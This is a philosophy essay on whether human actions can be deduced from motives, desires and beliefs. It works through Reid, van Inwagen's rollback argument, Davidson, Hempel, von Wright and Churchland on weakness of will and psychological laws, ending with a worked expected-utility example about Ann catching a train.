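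Reid compared opposed motives to lawyers arguing opposite sides of a case before a judge. The judge decides the case, so it would be weak reasoning to call one lawyer the more powerful advocate because the judgment went his way. Defenders of liberty likewise hold that the person decides between motives.

Reid then looked for a measure of strength that doesn't depend on which motive wins, and found two. Each suits a different kind of motive:

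- Animal motives, such as hunger and anger, act directly on the will. The strongest is the one that a person can yield to with ease but can resist only with effort. Reid called this the animal test.
- Rational motives act on the judgment, by convincing a person that an action is a duty or will serve his real good. The strongest is the one it is most his duty and his real happiness to follow. This is the rational test.

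Reid believed that the strongest animal motive always prevails in animals, which seem to have no self-command. But a badly frightened man who stays at his post acts on the motive that is strongest by the rational test and, most likely, weakest by the animal test. If he runs away, he acts on the motive that is strongest by the animal test and weakest by the rational one. People do both, so the principle that the strongest motive always prevails is false by either test.

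This argument works against anyone who measures strength by felt effort alone or by rational judgment alone. It does not rule out a measure that combines the two or uses neither. Reid saw that there might be other measures, and said that if someone found one distinct from success, we might be able to judge whether the principle is true.

### Measuring strength apart from success

Weights have such a measure. A shopkeeper can weigh two sacks on a spring scale before putting them on a balance, so saying that the pan with the heavier sack will sink is informative. Desires may also have such a measure, if the strength of a desire is its tendency to move a person to act. Because a tendency can appear on many occasions, an observer can estimate it from some and use the estimate to predict what the person will do on another. Economists do something similar when they infer preferences from choices,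 a method called revealed preference.

Suppose that over the past month Ann has given up a hot dinner and an hour's paid work to catch the six o'clock train, and has never given up anything to finish a cup of tea. Those choices let us rank the two desires before she chooses between them this evening. The claim that she will act on the stronger one could then turn out to be false, so it isn't empty.

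But desires change from day to day. If Ann stays and finishes her tea, someone can defend the principle by saying that she wanted the tea more this evening. Unless something other than her staying shows this, the principle is empty again. A useful measure of desire would have to apply close to the time of the action, and the observer would have to say beforehand what would count as a change in strength.

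Philosophers who study self-control also distinguish a desire's strength from whether it prevails. Mele (2013), in *Self-control, motivational strength, and exposure therapy*, asked whether people ever resist a desire that remains their strongest for a significant time, although they could act on it, and intentionally do something else. If "strongest" meant "the one that prevails", the answer would be no by definition.

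The question comes from a puzzle about self-control. Suppose a man wants another biscuit more than anything else at that moment, but believes he shouldn't have it. If people intentionally do only what they most want to do, it is hard to see how he could exercise self-control. As Mele explains, the philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith proposed that his self-control need not be an action. It might be something that happens in him, such as a thought that weakens the desire before he can act on it. Mele himself proposes that the man may take a small supporting step, such as reminding himself of his doctor's warning. He can want to take that step even while he wants the biscuit more than he wants to go without it.

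Both proposals preserve the link between what people most want and what they intentionally do. In *The Puzzle of Synchronic Self-Control and the Divided Mind*, Sripada argues that they limit willpower too strictly. On Sripada's account, motivation is divided between two systems, one of them deliberative, which allows stronger forms of willpower than either proposal does.

Sripada's division is a little like Reid's distinction between rational and animal motives. If it is correct, people can sometimes resist the desire that pulls on them hardest, as Reid believed. But this would not support Reid's view of liberty, because the laws of nature might still determine which system prevails. And if Mele is right that people act on their strongest motivation, that is a fact about people that doesn't follow from a definition alone. Reid's dilemma therefore shows that the principle is not self-evident,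 but some version of it could still be true.

### What regular conduct shows

Reid agreed with Hume that we reason from people's motives to their actions, "in many cases, with great probability". But he thought that inferring from this success that motives necessitate actions was very weak reasoning, because free people would also mostly choose what pleases them or what seems best for them. When the two conflict, foolish people would choose the immediate pleasure and wise people the greater, more distant good. Since people do behave this way, Reid argued, their behaviour gives us no reason to deny that they are free.

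The argument is easy to state in terms of probability. To find how far an observation should change the odds between two hypotheses, multiply the odds by

P(observation | necessity) / P(observation | liberty)

where each term is the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true. If people would follow their motives just as regularly under liberty as under necessity, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were. Reid went too far when he added that it would be more reasonable to draw the opposite conclusion, that people are free. By the same calculation, the observation supports neither side.

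A critic could object that the ratio isn't really 1. Reid defined liberty as a power over the determinations of one's own will, which doesn't imply anything about how people will use that power. He gets a prediction only by adding that people generally use it to pursue pleasure or their own good. That addition is reasonable, but his opponents need additions too. To predict anything from the claim that motives necessitate actions, they need to know which motives people have and how strong these are.

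The argument has less force against Hume, for whom necessity consists only in regularity and the inference we draw from it. On that definition, even the people Reid considers free act from necessity if they act regularly enough. Reid rejected the definition, pointing out that day regularly follows night but night doesn't cause day. A sailor can predict high water from the moon's position without knowing what causes the tides. Reid thought the natural sciences discover only the rules by which unknown causes act.

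Hume's prisoner can rely on his guards, much as the sailor relies on the moon, without knowing what produces the events he expects. Hume and Reid could agree completely about how confident the prisoner should be and still disagree about whether a guard has the power to let him go.

### Replaying the same choice

When Reid calls an action probable, he might be describing an observer's credence or the action's objective chance. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. An objective chance belongs to the situation itself, like a radium atom's chance of decaying within a century. An observer who lacks information can have a credence of 0.9 in an action that earlier events have already determined. We need only credences to make sense of Reid's remark about great probability. But if people's choices are undetermined, as he believed, those choices may also have objective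 chances.

Peter van Inwagen published what is now known as the rollback argument in 2000, and *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument* (Bernáth and Tőzsér, 2020) quotes it at length. In the argument, Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and nothing determines her choice. She tells the truth. God then returns the universe to exactly the state it was in a minute earlier and lets events run forward again, repeating this a thousand times. Alice sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth, and the proportion of each almost certainly settles down to some value, say a half. Van Inwagen argued that after 726 replays, observers could not escape the impression that what happens in the 727th will be simply a matter of chance. He concluded that the original choice was also a matter of chance, because it was no different from the replays, and that this holds even if God never replays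 anything. He then asked how Alice could have been able to determine the outcome.

The story doesn't depend on reversing time. Bernáth and Tőzsér suggest that God could instead erase Alice's memory of the choice and put every particle back where it was.

Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, sets the argument out with three premises, which can be put as follows:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the proportion of lies would become increasingly likely to settle at a definite number as the replays continued.
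2. If the proportion would settle at a definite number, the choice had an objective chance beforehand, equal to that number.
3. If a choice has a definite objective chance beforehand, it is not free.

It follows that no undetermined choice is free. This is a serious problem for libertarians, who hold that people have free will and that free will is incompatible with determinism.

Many libertarians reject premise 3. Some accept that a free decision can be a matter of chance, like a throw of a die, provided that the person's own beliefs, desires and character produce it in the right way. Laura Ekstrom objects that the argument fails if words such as "chance" and "luck" keep the same meaning throughout. Calling Alice's choice a matter of chance may mean only that nothing determined it, which libertarians already believe, or that it was out of her control, which still has to be shown. Shabo (2011),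 in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, replies that van Inwagen needs only a weaker premise than the one Ekstrom attributes to him.

Pruss (2022) found a different problem. If Alice's choice were replayed many times, the proportion of one choice might settle between 0 and 1, she might choose the same way every time, or the proportion might never settle. If she always chose the same way, that would be some evidence that her character or an outside force compelled her. Van Inwagen also treats a proportion that settles between 0 and 1 as evidence against her control. But the three outcomes cover every possibility, so they can't all be evidence against the same hypothesis.

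Suppose we start with a credence of 0.5 that Alice controls her choice, and give the three outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If a settled proportion would lower our credence to 0.45, and identical choices would lower it to 0.4, then a proportion that never settled would have to raise it to 0.75, because

0.6 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.5.

Pruss sees no reason to count an unsettled proportion as evidence for control. If it isn't, then at least one of the other outcomes isn't evidence against control.

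### Whether an undetermined choice has a chance

Buchak rejects premise 1, arguing that van Inwagen must be relying on the law of large numbers when he expects the proportion to settle. That law concerns repeated, independent trials in which an outcome has the same probability *p* every time. As the number of trials grows, the proportion of trials with that outcome is increasingly likely to be close to *p*. If Alice has a 0.3 chance of lying, then after 10,000 replays the proportion of lies will almost certainly be within two percentage points of 30%. But the law applies only if her lying has some probability to begin with. Van Inwagen was trying to prove that it does, so he can't assume it.

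Buchak argues that without that assumption, nothing rules out a series in which Alice lies the first time, tells the truth the next 9 times, lies the next 90 times, tells the truth the next 900 times, and so on. The proportion of lies is 10% after 10 replays, 91% after 100, 9.1% after 1,000 and 90.91% after 10,000, and it keeps swinging back and forth forever. Calling such a series very unlikely would again assume that her choices have chances.

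So a libertarian who accepts premise 3 can hold that free choices have no objective chance. Buchak mentions agent causation as one theory that could include this claim. Physics doesn't clearly rule out the claim. Buchak cites the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that quantum mechanics gives the probability of a result if somebody makes a certain measurement, but not the probability that anybody will make that measurement.

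Timothy O'Connor, who also believes in agent causation, accepts that free choices have objective probabilities but denies that this makes them a matter of luck. He imagines having a 0.8 probability of deciding to join his students at the local pub. The probability measures how strongly he is inclined to go, and can be used to predict how often he would go on many similar occasions. It doesn't settle whether he will go tonight, because he can either act on the inclination or resist it.

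Bernáth and Tőzsér object that O'Connor can't have chances explain the overall proportion while the agent settles each case. If Alice settles every replay, she settles the whole sequence, and the sequence fixes the proportion, so the chances have nothing left to explain. Chance does help explain the proportion of heads when a fair coin is tossed. Two tosses can produce four equally likely sequences, two with one head and one with two heads. One head is therefore twice as likely as two, but only because which sequence occurs is a matter of chance.

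This objection assumes that an outcome can't have a chance if an agent settles it, but O'Connor would deny that. The coin calculation uses only the probability of each outcome and the independence of the tosses, so it would work equally well if each toss were a free choice with a chance of 0.5. But O'Connor still has to explain why people who can choose either way would, over many occasions, choose in proportions that match the chances. Derk Pereboom makes a related point, discussed by Bernáth and Tőzsér, that if the physics of Alice's brain already gives her choices certain probabilities, it would be a remarkable coincidence if her free choices always matched them. Bernáth and Tőzsér think O'Connor could reply that the same physical states help to make up her power to choose.

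O'Connor (2016) recalls two earlier reasons he gave for believing in these chances in *Probability and Freedom*, a reply to the philosopher Leigh Vicens. One is our experience of making decisions, and the other is that human beings emerged from physical causes that follow probabilistic laws. Vicens (2015) had argued in *Objective Probabilities of Free Choice* that neither introspection nor the metaphysics of causation gives us reason to think our free choices have particular probabilities. For example, Ann may feel more drawn to the train than to her tea without feeling that her probability of choosing it is 0.8.

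Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, agrees with Buchak that the replay story doesn't show that the proportion would settle, but argues that libertarians need chances anyway. Free agents must be able to act rationally, so the reasons they think better must tend to have more influence on what they do. If Alice is rational and thinks the case for honesty is much stronger, her reasons make it considerably more likely that she will tell the truth. The chance need not be a precise number. Van Inwagen's worry about luck would be just as serious if the chance were "about 0.8", or just "much higher than the chance of lying".

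Schlosser admits that this isn't a proof. Reasons might influence an undetermined choice without the choice having an objective probability, though Schlosser finds it very hard to see how. Conti, in *Against an Argument for Objective Probabilities of Undetermined Choices*, rejects a similar argument, that these choices have objective probabilities because we are more motivated to choose some options than others.

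Reid could resist Schlosser's argument at the start, since he held that rational motives "convince, but they do not impel". But his explanation of regular conduct makes it hard for him to do without chances. He expected free people to choose mostly what pleases them or what seems best for them, and wise people to choose the greater good. This expectation is hard to understand unless a wise person is more likely to make one choice than another, though the chance need only be rough.

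If Alice has a chance of about 0.7 of telling the truth, even an observer who knew everything about her up to the moment of choice could do no better than to always predict that she will tell the truth, and would be wrong in about three replays out of ten. If Buchak's alternative is correct, the observer could still form a credence from how Alice and people like her have behaved, but there would be no objective chance for that credence to match.

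## Adding a premise to make the action follow

Reid agreed that we can often predict actions like Ann's with great probability. Someone who wanted to deduce that she sets out would have to start from something like this:

1. Ann wants to catch the six o'clock train more than she wants anything else.
2. Ann believes that she will catch it if she leaves now, and only if she leaves now.

Premise 2 is slightly stronger than the belief Ann had before. Someone who thinks she must leave now to catch a train, but also thinks she will miss it anyway, has little reason to hurry.

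If wanting and setting out are distinct, both premises can be true while Ann stays in her chair. We could make the argument valid by adding "If 1 and 2 are true, Ann sets out", but we would need a reason to believe this new premise. A useful premise would be a general truth about people that has no exceptions, and we would have to be able to know before Ann moves that it is true and applies to her.

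### The practical syllogism

Aristotle's practical syllogism is a pattern of reasoning that starts from a desire and a belief and ends in an action. Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a collection of papers from 1963 onwards, gives the example of a man who wants to know the time. His desire supplies the general premise that any act of his that results in his knowing the time is desirable. His belief supplies the particular premise that looking at his watch will have this result. He could infer from these premises that looking at his watch is desirable, but Aristotle held that the conclusion is the act of looking itself.

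Ann could use the same kind of reasoning to conclude that leaving now is desirable, but she would be reasoning about trains, while an observer's argument is about Ann. *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes* (Sayre-McCord, 1989) separates the agent's reasoning, which uses the contents of her beliefs and desires, from an explanation of her action, which describes the beliefs and desires themselves.

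The agent's reasoning can be valid even when an observer's inference about the agent is not. "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" entail "Socrates is mortal". But "Ben believes that all men are mortal" and "Ben believes that Socrates is a man" do not entail that Ben believes Socrates is mortal, because he may never have considered the two beliefs together. Similarly, even if Ann's desire and belief give her a valid argument for leaving, she may not draw the conclusion or act on it. Davidson also points out that a practical syllogism contains only one reason, while people usually have to weigh several.

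### Wanting as a tendency to act

The observer's argument might need no extra premise if wanting something partly consists in a tendency to pursue it. This idea appears in the logical connection argument, which several philosophers used in the 1950s and 1960s to argue that desires do not cause actions. They started from Hume's principle that a cause and its effect are distinct, and claimed that a desire is not distinct from the action it explains. *The Logical Connection Argument* (Cam, 1978) separates several versions that both sides had confused.

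In *Free Action* (1961), A. I. Melden argued that we can't describe a desire without mentioning what it is a desire to do. He also argued that to give a motive for an action is to redescribe it. When a driver says he raised his arm to let others know he was about to turn, we learn that he was signalling. On Melden's view, this tells us more about what the driver did, but doesn't identify an earlier event that produced the movement.

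Neither point shows that a desire entails an action. Davidson notes that "I wanted to turn on the light" can be true when "I turned on the light" is false, even though the first sentence mentions turning on the light. Redescribing an event doesn't rule out a cause either, since we can redescribe an injury by its cause when we call it a burn. Cam observes that we can pick out a mental event by when it happened, such as the volition he had at 7.34 that morning, without mentioning what it was a volition to do.

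Melden also argued that it is incoherent to suppose that no desire has ever led anyone to try to get anything. He may have been right, but it wouldn't follow that every desire leads to an attempt. Similarly, paper might not count as money if nobody ever accepted it in payment, but a shopkeeper can still refuse a banknote.

Mendel Cohen, whom Cam quotes, made the stronger claim that a motive and a belief together determine *a priori* which action follows. One way to make this true is to define "Ann wants to catch the train" to mean that she will do anything she believes will get her onto it. Premises 1 and 2 then entail that she sets out, just as "this lump is soluble in water and is now in water" entails that it dissolves.

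But suppose Ann becomes absorbed in a telephone call, looks up at five past six and cries out in dismay. On this definition she didn't want to catch the train, although her dismay is good evidence that she did. Davidson rejected the definition because desires also show themselves in feelings and in other actions. Cam thinks Davidson did not successfully argue against treating wants as dispositions. A defender could say that wanting is a tendency to act that need not show itself on every occasion. That is more plausible, but it allows Ann to want to catch the train and still not set out.

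### From wanting to intending

The Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright replaced desire with intention in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971). His first version, as Cam reports it, was:

- A intends to bring about *p*.
- A considers that he cannot bring about *p* unless he does *a*.
- Therefore A sets himself to do *a*.

Intention makes the argument stronger, since people want many things that they have no intention of pursuing. But someone who intends at breakfast to catch the six o'clock train may change her mind by lunch, forget about the time or fall down the stairs. Von Wright revised the argument to deal with such cases. Applied to Ann, his final version runs:

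- From now on, Ann intends to catch the six o'clock train.
- From now on, she considers that she cannot catch it unless she leaves by twenty to six.
- Therefore, no later than when she thinks it is twenty to six, she sets herself to leave, unless she forgets about the time or is prevented.

"From now on" rules out a change of mind, and "when she thinks" allows for her being wrong about the time. The last clause covers forgetting and accidents, but it also weakens the conclusion. Even if the argument is valid, it shows only that Ann will set out, forget or be prevented. To deduce that she will set out, we need to know that she will neither forget nor be prevented, and her intention doesn't guarantee this.

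Even the weaker conclusion is open to doubt. Suppose Ann remembers the time and nothing prevents her from going, but she just sits there. Von Wright could say that she no longer intended to go. He argued that we can't verify the premises without verifying the conclusion, or vice versa, and inferred that they are not logically independent.

Cam replies that in standard cases we can verify the intention and the action separately. Ann might tell her sister at half past five that she means to go, with her ticket bought and her bag by the door, which is good evidence of her intention before she gets up to leave. If her failure to get up would automatically cancel that evidence, von Wright's argument is valid, but nobody can be certain of its premises until Ann gets up.

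### Rational agents

Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, argued in his 1961 address *Rational Action* that explanations of actions have the same general logical form as other explanations. In the standard case, a general law and some particular facts together entail the event. According to Davidson, Hempel thought the missing premises concern rationality, so a full explanation of Ann's leaving would be:

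- Ann had a certain desire and a certain belief.
- Any rational agent with that desire and belief sets out.
- Ann was a rational agent.
- So Ann set out.

Hempel treated rationality as a character trait that only some people have and that can come and go. If it is a trait like patience, the general premise is false, because a very sensible woman can still be daydreaming at twenty to six, just as a patient man can lose his temper once. Davidson adds that explanation doesn't need the trait, because people who lack it still act for reasons, though often bad ones.

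We can fix this by saying that Ann was rational about this desire and this belief at this moment. Davidson doubted that anyone could test this except by seeing whether she acted on them. If there is no other test, the premise that rational agents act on their reasons is just part of what we mean by "rational".

Hempel replied that the assumption of rationality isn't empty, because people often reason badly, ignore information or fail to act on reasons they have. Davidson agreed that they do, but pointed out that a law would have to state, in terms we can check, when people will act on their reasons.

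"Rational" can also describe what people ought to do. William Dray held that we explain an action by showing that it was reasonable given the agent's beliefs and desires. This may help us understand why Ann left, but we can infer from it only that she had good reason to leave. The rule that rational agents maximise expected utility sets a stricter standard, but we can't infer from it whether Ann will meet that standard this evening.

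### A psychological law

Paul Churchland tried to state a law with all the necessary conditions in a 1970 paper, *The Logical Character of Action-Explanations*. Campbell (1993), in *Reasons, Causes, and Eliminative Materialism*, lists six conditions under which a person does something, A, because he wants a certain goal:

1. He wants the goal.
2. He believes that doing A is a way to achieve it in the circumstances.
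3. He doesn't believe that there is another way to achieve it that he likes as much as A, or more.
4. No other desire, or set of desires, overrides his desire for the goal.
5. He knows how to do A.
6. He is able to do A.

Davidson treats this as a predictive law under which the person does A whenever all six conditions hold. It improves greatly on "people do what they want". Condition 3 allows for the possibility that Ann would rather take a taxi to the station, and condition 4 for the possibility that she hears a child cry upstairs as she reaches for her coat.

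However, the law doesn't cover ties. Reid's man with two hundred equal shillings likes no coin more than another, so condition 3 fails for each coin. He still pays his debt, but the law doesn't apply to his choice of coin.

Condition 4 is hard to check. Davidson objected that it is unclear how we can show that one desire overrides another except by seeing which one the person acts on. Reid raised the same difficulty about the "strongest" motive.

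Condition 6 deals with paralysis, but "able" has two meanings. If it means that the person would succeed if he tried, then Chisholm's man, who is too frightened of Boston to choose to go there, counts as able to go, and the law wrongly predicts that he will go if he has reason to. If it means that he can also bring himself to try, we need a way to distinguish people who can't bring themselves to try from people who could but don't.

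Physical paralysis matters less when we are predicting only what Ann undertakes, because it keeps her from undertaking an action only if it stops her from trying, as fainting would.

In Davidson's main counterexample, which is simpler, a person satisfies all six conditions but fails to put the desire and the belief together. Ann may want to catch the train and believe that leaving now will get her there, but be thinking about a crossword. Or she may believe that she has to leave at 5:40, and see that it is 5:40, without concluding that she has to leave now. Davidson saw no more reason to expect people to always act on their reasons than to draw every conclusion their beliefs entail.

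We could add a seventh condition, that the person has connected the desire with the belief and concluded that A is the thing to do. But Ann might reach this conclusion and then change her mind while looking for her keys, so all seven conditions must hold until she acts. Even then, she may think that leaving is the thing to do and still not leave.

### Weakness of will

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* uses "weakness of will" to mean acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgment, that is, one's judgment about which option is best overall. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that anyone ever does this.

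Davidson thought people obviously do act against their better judgment, and that their motive is not always pleasure. He imagined relaxing in bed and remembering that he hadn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and getting up might spoil his sleep, so he judges it better to stay in bed. But he can't shake the feeling that he ought to brush them, and he wearily gets up. People who act this way don't always lose control of themselves, either. Davidson quotes J. L. Austin's example of a diner who takes two portions of ice cream when there is only one for each person, and does it calmly, "even with finesse".

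Such cases are puzzling because of two principles that Davidson found self-evident:

- **P1.** If an agent wants to do *x* more than he wants to do *y*, and believes himself free to do either, then he will intentionally do *x* if he does either *x* or *y* intentionally.
- **P2.** If an agent judges that it would be better to do *x* than to do *y*, then he wants to do *x* more than he wants to do *y*.

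Suppose Ann judges that it would be better to leave than to finish her tea. P2 implies that she wants to leave more than she wants to finish it. P1 then implies that she will leave if she believes she is free to do either and does one of them intentionally. Yet she intentionally finishes her tea. This is a counterexample to P1 if she wanted more to leave, and to P2 if she wanted more to finish the tea.

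Many philosophers reject P2, since we often don't want to do what we think best. On that view, weakness of will is no objection to the argument about Ann, because a weak-willed Ann would want the tea more, and premise 1, that she wants the train above all, would be false. But weakness of will is still an objection to any law based on what people judge best, and to Hempel's premise if rational people can have moments of weakness.

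Another response is that people who seem weak-willed are under compulsion, so they don't act freely and intentionally against their judgment. Davidson took weak-willed action to be free of compulsion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers dispute whether and how weakness of will can be distinguished from compulsion.

P1 specifies which option Ann will take if she intentionally takes one of them, but it doesn't entail that she does anything. If she falls asleep, she neither leaves nor finishes her tea intentionally, and P1 still holds. To deduce that she leaves, we would also need to know that she will intentionally do one or the other.

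Davidson's own solution keeps P1, P2 and weakness of will by distinguishing two kinds of judgment. He compared practical reasoning to forecasting the weather. A falling barometer makes rain likely and a red evening sky makes it unlikely, so neither sign alone entitles us to conclude that it will probably rain or that it probably won't. Each supports a forecast only relative to that sign. Reasons for acting work similarly. Ann's judgment that leaving is better, all things considered, has the form

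*pf*(leaving is better than staying, *e*)

where *e* is everything she takes to be relevant, and *pf*, for *prima facie*, means that *e* supports the judgment. This differs from the outright judgment that leaving is better than staying. P1 and P2 link only outright judgments to action. So a weak-willed Ann judges that everything she knows supports leaving, but judges outright that staying is better, and stays. She is irrational, but she doesn't contradict herself.

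On this account, nobody ever acts intentionally against an outright judgment, though many people would say the diner with the ice cream does. Even if we knew exactly what Ann thought best in the light of everything, we couldn't deduce her outright judgment, which we need in order to predict what she will do. Davidson held that a rational person follows a "principle of continence", which is to do whatever seems best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. But people can break this principle, so using it to predict Ann again requires the premise that she will be rational this evening.

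### Causes without strict laws

Davidson also explained how reasons can cause actions without psychological laws that would let us deduce one from the other. He took a reason to consist of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that a particular action is of that kind. Ann's reason for leaving is her desire to catch the train and her belief that leaving will let her catch it.

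Davidson argued that such a reason explains an action only if it causes it. Suppose Ann wants to catch the train and knows it is time to go, but runs out of the house because a wasp is chasing her. She had a reason to leave, and she left, but not for that reason. Davidson thought the difference between this case and leaving *because* she wanted to catch the train is whether her reason caused her to leave. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, most philosophers of the time believed reasons could not be causes, and Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning this consensus.

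Davidson's opponents objected that causes require laws, and that there is no law by which everyone with Ann's reasons leaves the house. Davidson replied that if one event causes another, some law covers them, but the law may describe them in different terms. In his example, a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages, and Davidson thought it only slightly less ridiculous to look for one about hurricanes and catastrophes. A precise law would describe the two events in the terms of physics.

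In his 1970 paper *Mental Events*, Davidson combined three claims that seem inconsistent, as Campbell explains:

- Some mental events cause physical events, or physical events cause them.
- Wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers them.
- No strict law allows us to predict or explain mental events as mental events.

They are consistent if every mental event is also a physical event. When Ann comes to want the train, that is an event in her nervous system, and a strict physical law may link it to her movements. But the events we group as desires to catch a train need not have anything physical in common, so no law covers them as a group. Davidson called this view anomalous monism.

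Campbell gives one reason why Davidson thought psychology could have no strict laws of its own. A desire leads to action only in combination with other beliefs and desires, and there is no limit to how many of these may matter. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, gives another reason, which is that we can attribute beliefs and desires to people only if we assume they are broadly rational. So if Ann stays at home, we may keep seeing her as rational by giving up a generalisation about people who want to catch trains, which we couldn't do if the generalisation were a strict law.

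On this view, no law about desires and beliefs completes the argument about Ann. A strict law would have to start from a mechanism description of her. Ted Honderich objected that Ann's desire would then produce its effects only through its physical properties, so the fact that it is a desire for a train would make no difference. Campbell accepts this objection, but it concerns how reasons explain actions and does not affect Davidson's denial of strict psychological laws.

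### The climber's grip

Another problem with the step from causes to undertakings is that a desire and a belief can cause the very movement they give someone a reason to make, without that person undertaking to make it. Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could be rid of both by loosening his hold. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens, but he doesn't loosen it intentionally or undertake to do so.

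So even if we knew that Ann's desire and belief would cause her legs to carry her out of the door, we couldn't deduce that she sets out for the train, because the desire and belief would also have to cause the movement in the right way.

David Armstrong suggested that the chain of causes must match the agent's practical reasoning. This handles another example that Davidson discusses, in which a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The gunman had planned for the bullet to kill the victim, so the chain of events doesn't match his plan.

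The climber's case is harder because the deviation happens inside him, between his reasons and his movement. Requiring that he also want to loosen his grip doesn't help, since that desire could unnerve him too. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for reasons to cause an action. If "the right way" means whatever way makes a movement an intentional action done for those reasons, the premise already includes the fact that Ann undertakes something.

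### Other things being equal

Because the law has so many exceptions, we might hedge it by saying that, other things being equal, people who want something most and believe that a certain act will get it will do that act. In *Wants and Acts*, Francisco (1974) considers a similar principle, that if someone wants to do something then, other things being equal, he will do it. He concludes that neither this principle nor the other main candidates establish a logical connection between wants and acts.

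The hedge sometimes has a definite meaning. Davidson took it to mean "provided there is not something he wants more" when he derived P1 from a remark by Stuart Hampshire. But that condition rules out only stronger rival desires, so Ann may meet it and still not act because she forgets the time.

Churchland later defended hedged laws by comparing psychology with physics. Someone who believes that P, and that if P then Q, will believe that Q, "barring confusion, distraction, and so on". Similarly, the simple gas law gives a gas's temperature from its pressure and volume, barring very high pressure or density.

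The comparison with the gas law shows that a law with exceptions can be useful and well supported. But physicists can say at what pressures a gas departs from the simple law, and by roughly how much, while nobody has replaced the "and so on" in the psychological law with a complete list of exceptions. That list would include confusion and distraction, but also sedatives, strokes and blows to the head, which fall outside psychology as Churchland's conditions describe it. The more complete the list becomes, the more it draws on a mechanism description.

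We could avoid the list by saying that people act on their strongest desire unless something stops them. If "something stops them" just means that they don't act on it, the law is true whatever happens. The law has more content if we require independent evidence of whatever interfered. If Ann stays at home, there must be a sedative in her blood, a telephone call or something else that we could detect without relying on the fact that she stayed. This hedged law could turn out to be false, and could support good predictions.

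To deduce that Ann sets out, though, we would have to know that every failure has such a cause and that nothing will interfere this evening. The calm diner makes the first doubtful, because the ice cream was the only obvious thing that interfered with him. The second covers everything that might affect Ann, which includes much more than what she wants, believes and perceives.

None of the premises considered so far completes the argument. Some are false, such as the claim that people with Hempel's trait of rationality always act on their reasons. Others are true by definition, such as the claim that people who are rational at a given moment act on their reasons at that moment. Churchland's law is false as stated, and incomplete if an open-ended hedge is added. These failures don't prove that no better premise exists. Davidson's argument that there are no strict psychological laws would rule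 out a strict law linking desires and beliefs to actions, but it depends on his account of how we attribute beliefs and desires.

### The case from function

The best objection to this verdict is that a premise can be true by definition and still be useful. Sayre-McCord argues that we define beliefs and desires partly by their function in producing behaviour. If we define something by its function, its link to its effects can be both conceptual and causal. A pump, for example, is by definition a device for moving fluid, and it also causes fluid to move.

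Sayre-McCord also defines the relevant desire and belief more carefully than premises 1 and 2 do. The desire must remain undefeated after all the agent's conflicting inclinations and plans have had their effect. The belief must be about the best way to satisfy that desire, given everything that has influenced her, whether or not she is aware of it. If Ann has an undefeated desire to catch the train and believes that leaving now is the best way to do so, no rival desire or better plan keeps her at home.

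Such an explanation also does more than redescribe what Ann does. Sayre-McCord points out that if a coherent story were enough to show that something has beliefs and desires, we could say that rocks lie still because they want to please people and believe that lying still is the best way to do it. We could also attribute beliefs to a hollow tin-foil man whom someone moves with magnets from a rooftop. If desires are instead real states inside people, whether Ann has one is a substantial question. We might even answer it before she acts, just as we can learn that a lump of sugar is soluble by dissolving another piece from the same bag.

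This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a premise just because it is true by definition. But things don't always perform their functions. A heart that misses a beat is still a heart. If desires are like this, Ann can have an undefeated desire and the right belief but fail to act on them, as when she forgets the time. The argument would then also need the premise that her mind will work normally this evening, which raises the same problem as the hedged law.

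A defender could insist that a state which fails to produce the action was never an undefeated desire. Then Ann's desire and belief entail that she sets out, but everything that made her action uncertain now makes it uncertain whether she has such a desire. Her ticket, her packed bag and what she told her sister are excellent evidence that she wants, in the ordinary sense, to catch the train, but weaker evidence of a state that is certain to make her set out. Neuroscientists might one day detect such a state before she moves, but they would be relying on a law about her brain, so the deduction would depend on a mechanism description as well as on what she wants and believes.

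## What decision theory adds

Decision theory offers a more exact premise than Churchland's law. It replaces "Ann wants the train most" and "Ann believes she must leave now" with numbers for how strongly she prefers each possible outcome (her utilities) and how confident she is of the relevant facts (her credences). A choice rule takes these numbers and returns the option or options she will choose.

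The best-known rule is to maximise expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in the state of the world that would produce it. If option *a* leads to outcome O₁ in state S₁, to O₂ in state S₂, and so on, then

EU(*a*) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + Cr(S₂) × U(O₂) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ)

where Cr stands for credence and U for utility.

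Suppose Ann has noticed that the six o'clock train sometimes runs late. If she leaves now, she will catch it either way. If she finishes her tea first, she will catch it only if it is late. Her credences are at the top of each column, and her utilities are in the cells:

| | Train on time (0.8) | Train late (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 10 | 10 |
| Finish tea first | 1 | 11 |

EU(leave now) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10

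EU(finish tea first) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3

We can now argue as follows:

1. Ann's options are to leave now and to finish her tea first.
2. Her credences and utilities are those in the table.
3. Ann undertakes an option whose expected utility is at least as high as that of every other option.
4. So Ann leaves now.

This argument is valid and gives us more than the earlier versions did. If Ann's credence that the train is on time fell below 0.1, finishing the tea would have the higher expected utility, and the same premises would entail that she stays. The rule fails to determine an action only when options tie. Reid's two hundred shillings all have the same expected utility, so the rule doesn't settle which one the man hands over.

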